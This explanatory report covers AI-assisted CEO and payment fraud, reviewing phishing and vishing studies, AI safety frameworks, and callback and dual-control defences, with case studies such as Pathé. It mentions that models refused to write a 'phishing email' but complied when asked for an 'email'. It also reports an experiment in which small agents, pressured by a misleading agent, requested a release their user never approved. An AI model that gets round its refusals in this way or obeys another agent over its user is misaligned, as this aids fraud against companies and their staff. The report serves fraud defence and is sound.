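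A skilled impostor could still weaken such checks indirectly, for example by talking the clerk out of a callback. AI also makes it easier to contact everyone who might object, as the criminals did with the head of treasury at Fideuram. Persuasive skill should therefore matter most where one employee can complete a payment alone, and least where someone the criminals can't reach has to approve it.

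### Do people fall for AI-written phishing more often?

Several trials have tested whether AI can write good spear phishing emails, which are tailored to the recipient. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 101 people, mostly from universities, to receive one of four kinds of email. Of those who got a lightly adapted spam email, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI researched and wrote by itself, and 56% when a person could correct the AI's work.

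Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rates for AI and human experts could easily differ by 20 points. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person. The trial shows that AI can write effective phishing emails, but it doesn't show that AI is as good as an expert who tailors every message.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, made that comparison in a much larger trial. They sent emails to about 7,700 employees of a German university as part of its phishing training.

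| Type of email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 4.1% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 24.2% |

The researcher used the same kind of public information as the AI and spent seven minutes on each of 100 emails. This skilled person was more than twice as successful as the AI. But Czybik and colleagues used fairly small models that they could run on their own hardware, and the best current systems would probably do better.

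Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but this compares two different groups of people. Only employees with information about them online received personalised emails, while most of the generic ones went to employees without any. Some employees with public information also got the generic AI email, and between 5.6% and 7.6% of them clicked, depending on how much information there was. Compared with that group, employees who got personalised emails clicked only about one and a half times as often. Personalisation made little difference for employees with the most information online, of whom 6.3% clicked on a personalised email and 5.6% on the generic one. They found that the AI tended to paraphrase long profiles, which made the emails less specific.

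Neither trial tested obedience, since the emails mostly offered things such as research collaborations and conference invitations. Clicking a link is also far less serious than sending £180,000. The university had warned its staff to expect phishing, which may have made the click rates lower than in an ordinary office, but it also let the emails through its spam filter, which may have made them higher.

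*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on why tailored emails work. The researchers asked 180 American workers to rate phishing emails that an AI had written about their own workplaces. The emails had four levels of detail, from just the employer's name to a coworker and a shared project. Each extra level raised the odds that people said they'd click by 28%, so going from the lowest level to the highest roughly doubled them (1.28³ ≈ 2.1). Over the same range, ratings of how convincing the emails were rose by only about 7 points out of 100, which is another reason not to read a change in ratings as a change in actions. The click results also cover only what people said they would do, knowing that the emails were fake.

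Accurate details made the emails more believable, while wrong or vague ones made people suspicious. Emails from a named person who mentioned a coworker also did better than emails from a department, although Francia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. This fits the earlier phone experiment, in which calls claiming to be from a local payroll office fooled more people than calls claiming to be from the IRS. AI seems to help with such emails mainly by making it easier to research the recipient, which is quite different from producing the long arguments that worked in the persuasion experiments.

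### Can an AI run a scam call by itself?

In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built a system that could hold a phone conversation without human help. It transcribed what the other person said, used GPT-4 Turbo to write a reply and spoke it in a synthetic voice. They tested it on 240 people who played the secretary of an invented company. Each participant took three calls, one from a scammer who posed as another company's chief executive, an IT specialist or someone from human resources. The scammer asked for the chief executive's direct number, a password or a Social Security number.

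In total, 124 participants (52%) gave away the information. They included 46 of the 60 who had only been told to act professionally, and 20 of the 60 who heard that criminals had already targeted the company by phone. The secrets were fictional, so participants had nothing to lose, and some probably thought that being helpful was part of the role. The experiment shows that an automated caller can get people to reveal secrets, but because no human scammers made calls, it doesn't show whether an automated caller works better than a person.

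Of the 116 participants who gave nothing away, 48 put the caller off without flatly refusing, by saying they weren't authorised, offering to transfer the call or suggesting an email. A clerk can do this without winning an argument or deciding whether the caller is genuine. However, Figueiredo and colleagues had told the system not to insist too much, and a more insistent one might have succeeded more often. Longer calls succeeded less often, so the study gives little support to the idea that more conversation helps an impostor, but the calls may have run longer because people were reluctant.

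Newer studies are larger but not always more informative. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) analysed 18,648 simulated scam conversations, but AI systems played both the scammer and the victim. Such simulations may help developers test their models, but they can't show how often a person would pay.

### Cheaper attempts

AI could increase fraud without making any single attempt more likely to succeed, because:

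total losses = number of attempts × success rate × average loss

Persuasion experiments are relevant mainly to the success rate. The phishing trials suggest that AI has a larger effect on the number of attempts, because it makes each one so cheap. Czybik and colleagues' AI emails cost about $0.03 each. Seven minutes of a person's time costs about $0.64 at $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues used in their own calculations. The cost of each click is the cost of an email divided by the click rate:

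AI: $0.03 / 0.10 = $0.30

Person: $0.64 / 0.242 ≈ $2.64

The AI was less than half as successful per email, yet its clicks cost about a ninth as much.

However, not every click on a phishing link leads to a payment. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, the journal version of their study, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. Such an estimate depends on the share of clicks assumed to lead to money. Their original paper used between 0.6% and 7.9%, based on how often legitimate advertising leads to sales, and left out the time it takes to turn a click into money. That time matters in CEO fraud, where most of the work goes into calls, forged documents and bank accounts.

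By making attempts cheaper, AI should affect small frauds more than large ones. Suppose a criminal wants to take $3,000 from a small company and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. Each attempt is then worth $3 on average. Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes to research and write one email by hand, which would cost about $3.10 at the Russian wage, so the criminal would lose money. They estimate that AI can do it for four cents, which would make the same fraud very profitable. For a gang trying to steal $2.85 million from a bank, the difference between $3.10 and four cents hardly matters. AI may therefore expose many small companies to tailored impersonation that was once worthwhile only against large targets.

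### How AI safety policies classify the risk

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they will test for. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025, in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

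OpenAI's reason for removing persuasion was that it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and quoted the highest threshold in the old version, a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Whether or not OpenAI was right to remove it, that threshold would have been a poor warning of payment fraud. An impostor needs to persuade only some of his targets, and most of the people Chikli targeted never paid. OpenAI's investigations into misuse are more relevant, because they could find people using its products to commit fraud.

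Google DeepMind has done the opposite. In September 2025, it added a threshold for "harmful manipulation". Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the threshold, which covers models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps this category and ties it to large-scale harm. Google also introduced a lower warning level for some other risks, but not for manipulation. One fraudulent payment would probably not count as large-scale harm, though thousands of automated frauds might.

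Google DeepMind's tests resemble fraud more closely than opinion surveys do, because they also measure what people do. But the nine studies that King describes, with more than 10,000 participants, did not cover audio, video or AI agents, which the company planned to study next. The tests could therefore miss a model that is mediocre at arguing but very good at running a phone call in the finance director's voice.

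The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. The code's definition includes deception and the targeting of important decision-makers, so it could cover a fake chief executive who calls a bank's chairman. The International AI Safety Report 2026 discusses scams under criminal uses of AI-generated content and puts influence and manipulation in a separate section. That division suits payment fraud better, since an impostor can succeed by misleading the victim only about who is calling.

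To measure impersonation, researchers would need to put people in a simulated finance office and count payments. They could randomly vary whether an AI or a person makes the call, whether the caller claims to be the boss, and whether a colleague has to approve the transfer. They would also need to ask some participants whether they believed the caller.

Even with good tests, developers would find this misuse hard to block. Heiding and colleagues found that most models refused to write a "phishing email" but would write the same thing when asked for an "email". An order to pay a deposit looks like any other business message, and only the sender's intentions make it a fraud. Czybik and colleagues ran openly available models on their own hardware, so no developer could have seen or refused their requests.

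## Do callbacks stop fraudulent payments?

A forged payment order can look or sound exactly like a genuine one, but the person who supposedly gave it knows whether they did. In a callback, the clerk asks that person instead of trying to judge the voice or email. This works only if the clerk reaches the real person and waits for their answer before paying.

### How to make a callback

A sound callback has six steps:

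1. Hold the payment, whatever deadline the request gives.
2. Find the requester's number in a record that the company made before the request arrived, such as the staff directory.
3. Call the requester on that number.
4. Ask them to confirm the request, the amount and the receiving account.
5. Write down who called, which number they used and what the requester said.
6. Release the payment only if everything matches.

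The director may really want to pay a deposit but have taken the account number from a forged email. *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money* therefore recommends that someone who wasn't on the original call also confirm the account, using information the callers didn't supply.

Several companies called to verify a request and still lost money. Wells Fargo's *Understand business email compromise fraud* describes a client whose employee, Tom, got an email from an apparent supplier asking to change its bank account. It was a busy day, so he called the number in the email to confirm, then made the change. His team sent $620,000 the next day.

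Calling a number in the message verifies nothing, because whoever wrote the message chose who would answer. A criminal will confirm his own request, as the fake lawyer did in the New York case.

An incoming call has the same flaw, because the clerk didn't choose who is on the line and callers can fake the name or number on the screen. Hurley (2026), writing for IT Brew, quotes advice to hang up on any call from your bank and ring the bank yourself. The same advice works for a call from the finance director, though a clerk needs more courage to hang up on her.

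The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), a US body for corporate finance staff, surveys treasury professionals about payment fraud every year. In the latest survey (AFP, 2026), one respondent described staff who called the number in an email from someone posing as a client and accepted new bank details. The money still went to the real client because the company's system failed to save the new details correctly.

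SJ Computers called its supplier about a fraudulent payment request but paid before hearing back. In March 2021, its chief executive received invoices with new bank details for a regular supplier. He phoned the supplier and left a voicemail, according to the court's order in *SJ Computers, LLC v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America* (D. Minn. 2022). When the supplier hadn't called back by the deadline on the invoices, he paid the criminal $593,555.

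At Principle Solutions, the bank held a fraudulent payment, but the employee called the wrong person to verify it. Insurance Journal's *Court Rules Events After Email Instruction Don’t Erase Claim for Phishing Loss* (2019) describes how the company's controller received an email in July 2015, apparently from her managing director, about a secret acquisition. The email referred her to a London lawyer, who told her to wire $1.7 million to China. A Wells Fargo fraud investigator stopped the wire and phoned her to ask whether it was legitimate. She checked with the lawyer, who said he had spoken to the managing director, and the bank released the money. She learned of the fraud the next day, when she spoke to the managing director herself.

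### Why the check has to be compulsory

If people make these payments because they are complying with authority, an optional callback will fail most often when the order seems to come from a superior who wants secrecy. A clerk who has been told to keep the payment secret has to decide for himself to question what appears to be the finance director's order.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) uses an invented video call to illustrate the problem. A fake chief executive asks to skip the normal process, saying the board wants the deal done quietly. When the employee asks to check with the chief financial officer, the caller says there is no time and adds, "I'm counting on you". The paper treats this refusal as a warning sign, since a real chief executive would not normally resist a check.

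A request to skip the callback is a useful warning sign only if real executives follow the rule. Suppose a company gets 1,000 genuine payment requests from executives for every forged one, and the impostor always asks to skip the callback. If real executives ask to skip it 2% of the time, the clerk hears 20 genuine requests to skip it for every forged one, and he will learn to go along with them. If real executives never ask, every request to skip the callback comes from an impostor.

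People also skip checks for reasons that have little to do with rank. *An application of cyberpsychology in business email compromise* (2020), a review of research on the fraud, notes that employees may take shortcuts to meet business goals. Nobody outranked the chief executive of SJ Computers, but he paid because a supposed supplier had set a deadline.

The deception reading also favours a compulsory check, because a check that people make only when they feel suspicious will miss a fake that nobody suspects. *Star Title Partners of Palm Harbor, LLC v. Illinois Union Insurance Company* (2022), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, describes a fraud against a Florida firm that handles house sales. The firm needed to pay off a seller's mortgage, so an employee phoned the lender for the payoff figure and was told to email. The reply came from a criminal and included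 a payoff statement and transfer instructions. The employee knew that fraud was common in her industry and said she would have taken extra steps if she had noticed any red flags. She noticed none, and the firm had no rule requiring anyone to call the lender to verify the account.

### What skipped calls cost

The share of forged requests that a callback catches is:

P(caught) = P(call made) × P(caught | call made)

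Suppose criminals send a company 100 forged requests and mark 80 of them confidential. Staff call back to check every ordinary request but only half of the confidential ones, and these calls catch 95% of the forgeries they check.

| Forged requests | Number | Calls made | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked confidential | 80 | 40 | 38 |
| Not marked confidential | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 57 |

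The callback procedure misses 43 forged requests, but would miss only 5 if staff called every time. Raising the tally of forgeries that a call catches from 95% to 99% would stop only about two more, whereas the company would stop 19 more if staff skipped the call in only a quarter of confidential cases.

The company might not notice the problem. Suppose it also handles 2,000 genuine requests in the same period, 40 of them confidential, and staff skip the call for half of those 40. They still call about 1,980 of the 2,000, or 99%. An auditor who looks at a random sample of payments will find almost perfect compliance, even though the calls catch only 57% of forgeries. To find the gap, the auditor would have to look at confidential and urgent payments separately.

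These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real rate at which staff skip callbacks.

### Protecting people who delay a genuine order

The clerk and his employer have different incentives. Suppose he thinks there is a 5% chance that the £180,000 request is fake, and that delaying a genuine payment to check it would cost the company £500. Paying at once then costs the company £9,000 on average (0.05 × £180,000), while checking first costs it £475 (0.95 × £500) if the check always works, so the company should want him to check. But the clerk wouldn't be losing his own money, and he thinks there is a 95% chance that checking would irritate the real finance director for no reason.

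A company can change this by ruling that nobody, including the chief executive, may waive the callback, and that nobody will get into trouble for delaying a genuine order. *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* argues that an employee who holds a payment should be able to count on the company's support even if the caller really is the boss. Employees will believe that promise only if they have seen an executive wait for a callback without complaining.

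AFP also recommends that companies set standard payment times and look closely at any request for an emergency payment. If everyone knows that a new account takes a day to approve, the clerk can say so without accusing anyone.

The rule also has to cover executives who make payments themselves. The chief executive was the last step in SJ Computers' usual process, so once he decided to stop waiting for the supplier, he could send the money on his own.

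### How good is the evidence?

There seems to be no public controlled trial of callbacks, and no public comparison of a company's fraud losses before and after it introduced them. Researchers could run a trial by adapting the workplace phishing experiment in Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun's *Phishing in Organizations* (2021). They would send forged payment requests, mark a random half of them confidential, and count how many employees call back.

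There is no trial of callbacks, so the broadest evidence is AFP's January 2026 survey of 465 finance professionals. AFP asked them which measures their organisations used against business email compromise and how well they thought each one worked.

| Measure | Organisations that use it | Users who rate it very effective |
|---|---|---|
| Calling the payee on a number from official records | 94% | 63% |
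| Policies for verifying changes to invoices, bank and contact details | 96% | 58% |
| Ban on starting payments from emails or similar messages | 91% | 53% |
| Passcodes known only to the two parties | 42% | 52% |
| Training staff to identify fraudulent emails | 96% | 42% |

Callbacks got the best rating, but the ratings are opinions from people who often run the checks themselves. The 94% is the share of organisations that have adopted callbacks, and it doesn't measure how often their employees make them. Only about 28 of the respondents' organisations don't use callbacks, which is too few to reliably compare their losses with those of organisations that do.

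The survey question was also about calling the payee. A company could phone every supplier that changes its bank details and still have no rule about phoning its own chief executive. The survey is therefore better evidence about invoice fraud than about obedience to a fake boss.

Insurers' claims data come from real losses, but the published figures don't separate companies that made a callback from those that didn't. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) reports that the average amount stolen in a financial fraud rose from $245,000 in 2024 to $285,000 in 2025. Fraud became about a third more frequent among At-Bay's clients with revenues of $25 million to $100 million. At-Bay says such companies often lack the formal controls of larger ones, including checks on changes to suppliers' details. This is plausible, but comparing companies by size can't isolate the effect of a callback, because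 larger companies lost more per fraud, presumably because they make larger payments.

Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) attributes 85.3% of the insurer's losses in the first half of 2026 to phishing and other social engineering, meaning attacks that manipulate people. Transfer fraud, which uses forged payment orders, made up only 9.2% of losses. Extortion, which often starts with someone clicking a malicious link, made up most of the rest.

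The report also describes a recent fraud in which the chief financial officer of a small financial firm joined an audio-only Teams meeting. AI-generated voices of the chief executive and a well-known lawyer discussed an urgent acquisition, and the fake chief executive got him to wire the money. Resilience, which recovered the money, says that calling the real chief executive on a known number would have exposed the fraud before he sent it. That is very likely true, but a single case can't show how often people would make such a call.

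Insurers act as if callbacks work. Many standard crime policies require an employee who gets a transfer request to call back on a previously validated number, according to Brown & Brown's *The Ins and Outs of Social Engineering Coverage*. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Call Me Maybe*, some policies require the employee to use a different channel from the one the request came through, so replying to a suspicious email to ask for proof may not count.

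Insurers have money at stake, so their requiring callbacks is some evidence that callbacks work. But insurers would benefit from this condition even if callbacks did nothing, because it lets them refuse to pay when a client skipped one. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises policyholders, accuses insurers of using such conditions to quietly withdraw cover while still charging for it. Even when insurers pay, the cap is often low. *Social Engineering Fraud and Your Crime Policy*, published by Ward and Smith, gives a common range of $25,000 to $250,000. SJ Computers could claim only $100,000 of its $593,555 loss.

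Court records are the best source on whether someone made the check and how it failed, because both sides have reason to examine every step. The judge in SJ Computers' case noted that the company would have lost nothing if the chief executive had waited to hear from the supplier. In Star Title's case, the insurance policy covered only transfers that the firm had verified under its own procedures. The trial court found that the firm had not tried to verify the transfer, but the appeal court ruled against the firm for a different reason, without ruling on verification.

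These cases show how particular callbacks failed, but they can't give a success rate, because successful callbacks rarely reach a court.

### Challenge questions and code words

In July 2024, a Ferrari executive exposed an impostor by asking a question, without calling anyone. The account in Lepido (2024), *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*, comes from unnamed people familiar with the episode. The executive received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, though not from his usual number. The sender mentioned a big acquisition, told the executive to be ready to sign a confidentiality agreement and asked for "utmost discretion".

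Then the fake Vigna phoned, speaking with a convincing southern Italian accent. He said he was using a different number because the matter was confidential. The deal might run into problems related to China, he said, and he needed a currency hedge, a transaction that protects against changes in exchange rates. The executive grew suspicious and then noticed slightly mechanical intonations. He apologised and said he needed to identify the caller, who hung up when asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended to the executive a few days earlier.

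The question worked because the answer was recent and the two men had presumably discussed it in private. An impostor who had done some research could have given Vigna's birthday or named his previous employer. A criminal who had broken into Vigna's messages might even have known about the book, if Vigna had mentioned it there.

The Ferrari executive was already suspicious when he asked his question, so the case doesn't show that challenge questions would protect someone who believes the caller. He also knew Vigna well enough to think of a suitable question. An accounts clerk may share no private memories with the finance director, and the real director might forget a book she mentioned last week. Hanging up and calling Vigna's usual number would have checked whether he was the caller without relying on anyone's memory.

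A code word agreed beforehand avoids some of these problems. The clerk doesn't have to invent a question under pressure, and asking for the word is routine if the company requires it for every large transfer. In AFP's survey, 42% of organisations used such passcodes, which the two parties are supposed to keep out of email. But people can forget a code or write it down where a criminal can find it, and an impostor who hears it once can use it until someone changes it. An impostor who doesn't know the code can claim to have forgotten it and appeal to his supposed rank, so failure to give the code has to stop the payment, just as an unanswered callback does.

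### When a callback isn't enough

A callback works only if the phone number on file is genuine. A criminal could first ask a company to update a supplier's phone number, then ask it to change the bank account a few weeks later. An employee who followed the callback procedure would then call the criminal. Companies therefore need to verify a change of phone number through the old contact details before they rely on the new ones.

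Account records need the same protection. One of AFP's respondents described a criminal who took over a supplier's mailbox, sent fake invoices and asked for a change of bank details. Someone entered the new details before the treasury department could confirm them, and the fake invoices went through all the normal approvals.

A criminal may also control the finance director's real phone. Of organisations reporting fraud on company mobile devices, 36% had received texts from known numbers that criminals had compromised, though spoofed texts were far more common. If the criminal can also answer calls to the director's phone, the clerk will hear a cloned voice on a number he trusts. The quality of the clone then matters a great deal, because the callback has removed his main reason to be suspicious. For very large payments, the clerk could contact the director by a second route, such as an office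 landline or a colleague who can see her.

The real person can also give the wrong answer if the criminals have already deceived them, as they had deceived Fideuram's chairman.

In some frauds, employees never get the chance to make a callback. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) reports that in 20% of the insurer's transfer fraud cases, criminals sent false instructions straight to the bank. The company would miss those cases unless the bank called it to check.

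## When does a second approver add protection?

Under dual control, a payment needs two people to complete it. The clerk in the finance director's call would enter the £180,000 transfer, but the bank would not send the money until a colleague logged in and approved it.

Dual control is one form of separation of duties, the broader rule that no one person should control every step of a payment. Suppliers' bank details are the step that companies most easily overlook. A clerk who can change an account number and also pay the invoice can send money to a criminal, in complete good faith, before anyone else looks at it. A company can divide the work like this:

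| Person | Can do | Cannot do | Should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Enter a payment | Release it | An invoice or contract supports the amount |
| Keeper of supplier records | Change account details | Enter or release payments | The supplier has confirmed the new account in a callback |
| Approver | Release a payment | Edit it | The account matches the record, and the person who supposedly gave the order confirms it |

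The last column matters most. An approver who checks only that the clerk filled in the form correctly will release a forged order if the form is correct.

### Why two signatures can be worth little more than one

The chance that a forged order gets past both people is:

P(both pass it) = P(first passes it) × P(second passes it | first passed it)

As an illustration, suppose each person passes one forged order in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both pass 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of forged orders. But suppose the second person passes 60% of the forged orders that the first has endorsed. Then both pass 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. Out of every ten forged orders that the first person lets through, the second now catches only four, compared with nine when their mistakes are independent.

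Deference could produce that 60%. The approver sees the clerk's name on the payment and assumes the clerk has checked it, much as one of Milgram's participants assumed the experimenter would have stopped a dangerous session. The clerk may also assume the approver will check it. If relying on the approver makes the clerk careless enough to pass 20% of forged orders, the two together pass 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, which is more than one careful person working alone would pass.

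Two people who never defer to each other can still make the same mistakes if they look at the same evidence. Suppose 6 in 100 forged emails are good enough to fool anyone who relies on the email, and each person independently misses 4% of the others through inattention. Each person misses about 10% of forgeries (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.04). About 6% get past both people (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.04²), because the second person is also fooled by the very good forgeries.

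Adding more approvers helps little. If each further approver passes 60% of the fraudulent requests that reach them, it takes five of them after the first to get below the 1% that two independent approvers would let through. Five is probably an underestimate, since a form with four signatures probably gets less scrutiny than a form with one. Protection therefore depends much less on the number of signatures than on whether the second approver has information that the first didn't have and the criminal didn't supply.

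### Pathé Nederland

In March 2018, two senior managers at the Dutch arm of Pathé, a French cinema group, sent fraudsters €19,244,304 in less than three weeks. The details are public because the finance director, Edwin Slutter, challenged his dismissal in the Amsterdam District Court, which published its judgment.

*Details of Pathé Nederland's €19.2M Loss to "CEO-fraud" Revealed* (von Sychowski, 2018) reports that the fraud began on 8 March with an email to Dertje Meijer, the Dutch company's chief executive. The email appeared to come from the chief executive of the French parent and asked whether the accounting firm KPMG had been in touch. Meijer asked Slutter about it and replied that she had heard nothing. A second email said the group was buying a company in Dubai and asked her to pay €826,521, which Paris would return at the end of the month. She was to reply only to the French chief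 executive's "personal" address. *Internet con men ripped off Pathe NL for €19m in sophisticated fraud* (DutchNews.nl, 2018) quotes the impostor's demand for secrecy: "I and I alone will notify the affected parties in due time."

Meijer was surprised that the request had come to the Dutch subsidiary. She asked whether the deal could go ahead without the supervisory board, and the impostor said he would handle that. She forwarded the email to Slutter with the comment "Strange, is it not?"

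An invoice and a document with the names and signatures of the French chief executive and the family shareholders arrived the next day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Dutch Film Boss Sacked After €19m BEC Loss* reports that Meijer authorised the payment after consulting Slutter.

The impostor then asked for €2,479,563 by 13 March. Meijer asked to discuss it by telephone, but he replied by email that KPMG's standards didn't allow this. She sent that exchange to Slutter too. He answered, "Curious process. Never experienced anything like that," but they made the payment.

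Two more requests followed, supposedly for "communication and development". To meet them, the Dutch company had to draw on the French parent's cash pool, a fund shared by the group's companies. The last payment went out on 27 March. On 28 March the impostor again promised to repay the money, and headquarters in Paris asked what the withdrawals were for. When the two offices spoke by telephone, the fraud was obvious at once.

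The amounts alone should have made the managers suspicious. The first payment was supposed to be 10% of the purchase price, which implies a price of about €8.3 million. The second was exactly three times the first, bringing the total to 40%. By the end, the managers had sent about 2.3 times the purchase price. The impostor had given a separate reason for the later payments, but neither manager seems to have asked why those payments added up to more than the price of the company.

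Pathé dismissed both of them. Its outside investigators found no evidence that either had taken part in the fraud or known about it, and the court concluded that a professional gang had won their trust. Security Management's *ceo fraude kostte pathe 19 miljoen euro* reports that the judge thought Pathé had overstated its case that Slutter ignored warning signs. The judge annulled the dismissal but ended Slutter's contract from 1 December.

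The Pathé case is some of the best evidence for the compliance reading. Most victims describe their doubts only afterwards, when they have reasons to distort their accounts, but Meijer and Slutter wrote theirs down before they paid. It's unclear whether they doubted the sender, though. Both managers may have found the order very strange and still believed throughout that it came from their boss. The emails show that people will carry out an order they find odd, but not necessarily that they will pay someone they think may be a criminal.

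Slutter was well qualified to be a second approver. He had worked for years as an accountant at KPMG, the firm whose "standards" supposedly ruled out a phone call, and he noticed that the process was odd. But his knowledge of the deal seems to have come from emails forwarded by Meijer, who was also his chief executive. When the two compared notes, each learned that the other was uneasy but was carrying on anyway, and neither refused, just as nobody had refused on Arup's video call. The published accounts mention no call to Paris by either manager before the money was gone.

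The people in Paris who asked about the cash pool had a record of the withdrawals, and the impostor had not sworn them to secrecy. The criminals apparently never reached the New York bank's operations department either, though they did reach Fideuram's head of treasury.

### Does dual control reduce losses?

No public study seems to compare payment fraud losses at similar companies with and without dual control. The evidence comes from investigations of victims, surveys of fraud examiners and court cases, each incomplete in a different way.

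In October 2018, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported on nine listed companies that had lost money to business email compromise. Downes, Evangelakos and colleagues write in *SEC Issues Report of Investigation on Cyber-Related Frauds Perpetrated Against Public Companies* that the losses ranged from $1 million to over $45 million and were mostly unrecovered. The SEC examined whether the companies had broken the legal requirement to keep sufficient internal accounting controls, and decided not to take enforcement action. Akin Gump's *SEC Warns Companies of Potential Internal Accounting Control Violations* notes that such frauds exploit common procedures for wire transfers and don't need sophisticated hacking. The investigation covered only victims, though, so it can't show how often the same procedures had stopped forged orders at other companies.

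*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers a much larger set of 2,402 cases in which people stole from or defrauded their own employers. It compares the median loss with and without each of 18 controls. These don't include dual control or separation of duties. The closest is probably management review, in which managers look over accounts and transactions.

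| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 55% lower |
| Data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 | 53% lower |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 50% lower |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 50% lower |

The third row is a good reason not to read the last column as the effect of each control. It is hard to believe that writing a code of conduct halves what a dishonest employee steals. Organisations that have a code probably also have better accounts, more staff and more careful managers, and the same is likely to be true of those with management review. The survey also has a bias that understates the effect of controls, because it includes only organisations where a fraud took place and so leaves out those where a control prevented fraud altogether.

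Insider fraud also differs from impersonation in that a dishonest employee has to hide the theft from the reviewer, while a deceived clerk will explain the payment sincerely and may even press for approval. Review could therefore work less well against impostors than against dishonest employees, but we can't tell from ACFE's figures.

Investigators in the survey named a lack of controls as the main weakness in 33% of cases, and someone overriding existing controls in another 19%. Frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees. Executives' access to more money may explain most of that gap, but a second approver would also find them the hardest people to refuse.

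### Choice Escrow

The best-documented refusal of dual control led to a lawsuit. Choice Escrow and Land Title, a Missouri company, held buyers' money until their property purchases closed. It made its transfers through the website of BancorpSouth, its bank. The opinion by Wollman (2014), in *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank*, a decision of the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, explains how the bank's dual control would have worked:

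1. One employee logs in and submits a payment order.
2. The system holds the order in a separate queue and sends nothing to the bank.
3. A second employee logs in with a different username and password.
4. The second employee approves the order, and only then does the bank receive it.

Choice declined dual control and signed a waiver. In November 2009, one of its managers forwarded a phishing warning to the bank and asked whether it could limit foreign transfers. The bank replied that it couldn't block only foreign transfers, and offered dual control again. The manager said no, because a colleague was often alone in the office and dual control would be difficult "unless we all shared pass words".

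Soon afterwards, an employee fell for a phishing attack that installed a virus. The virus gave a criminal her username and password and let him imitate her computer, which defeated the bank's other security checks. On 17 March 2010 he sent $440,000 to Cyprus.

The court gave little weight to the staffing problem. Two employees with access to the system worked full time, and they didn't have to act at the same time. One could enter a payment in the morning and the other could approve it in the afternoon. Choice could also have given more people access. Sharing passwords would have defeated dual control by letting one person both enter and approve a payment.

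Under the applicable law, the customer bears the loss from a forged order if the bank offered a "commercially reasonable" security procedure and followed its agreed procedures in good faith. The court counted dual control as part of what the bank had offered, even though Choice had refused it, so Choice lost. But a procedure can be commercially reasonable without being the best available. The judges were deciding who should pay and had no figures on how many thefts dual control prevents.

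Wollman's main argument for a second approver is that phishing works because one recipient in every few thousand clicks, so two employees at the same company are unlikely to fall for the same scam. This assumes that their mistakes are independent. On that assumption, if each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of falling for it, both will do so once in four million attempts. In the hospital phishing trial, however, about 31% of staff fell for an email about vacation policy. At that rate, two employees would both fall for it about 9% of the time, even if their mistakes were independent. People who click don't always hand over a password, but the protection clearly depends on how convincing the email is.

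The court's other argument is stronger. With dual control, the criminal's order would have waited in the queue, where a second employee would have seen a payment that nobody at the company had made. The criminal couldn't have changed that fact from a stolen account. In CEO fraud, the second employee would see a payment that her colleague had made, and he would tell her in good faith that the finance director had ordered it. Dual control should therefore protect a company better against stolen passwords than against a convincing order, unless the second employee also calls the director.

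BancorpSouth's staff show how little protection an extra person can add. After each of Choice's orders cleared the security checks, one of six employees handled it, but their job was to route the money, not to question it. The forged order carried the note "invoice:equipment", which was odd for a company with little use for equipment, but nobody was responsible for noticing that.

### Can an AI agent be the second approver?

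A company that is short of staff, as Choice said it was, might use an AI agent, a program that can read documents and take actions by itself, as the second approver. An agent is always available and faces no consequences for annoying the boss. It counts as an independent approver under the same condition as a person does.

An October 2026 experiment in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) tested how agents respond to pressure from other agents. Boots used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to play an agent that prepares a factual brief for a user. A second agent, instructed to mislead the first, asked it to release the brief outside the organisation. The user had not approved a release. Boots changed parts of the second agent's message and counted how often the first agent requested the release anyway.

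Adding a claim of authority had no observed effect. The agents requested the unauthorised release in 60 of 60 cases both with and without the claim, so there was no room for an increase. A separate test checked whether the claim would get them to mark unsupported facts as verified, and they did so in 0 of 60 cases either way. These results give no sign that the agents can resist authority, since they requested the release even without the claim.

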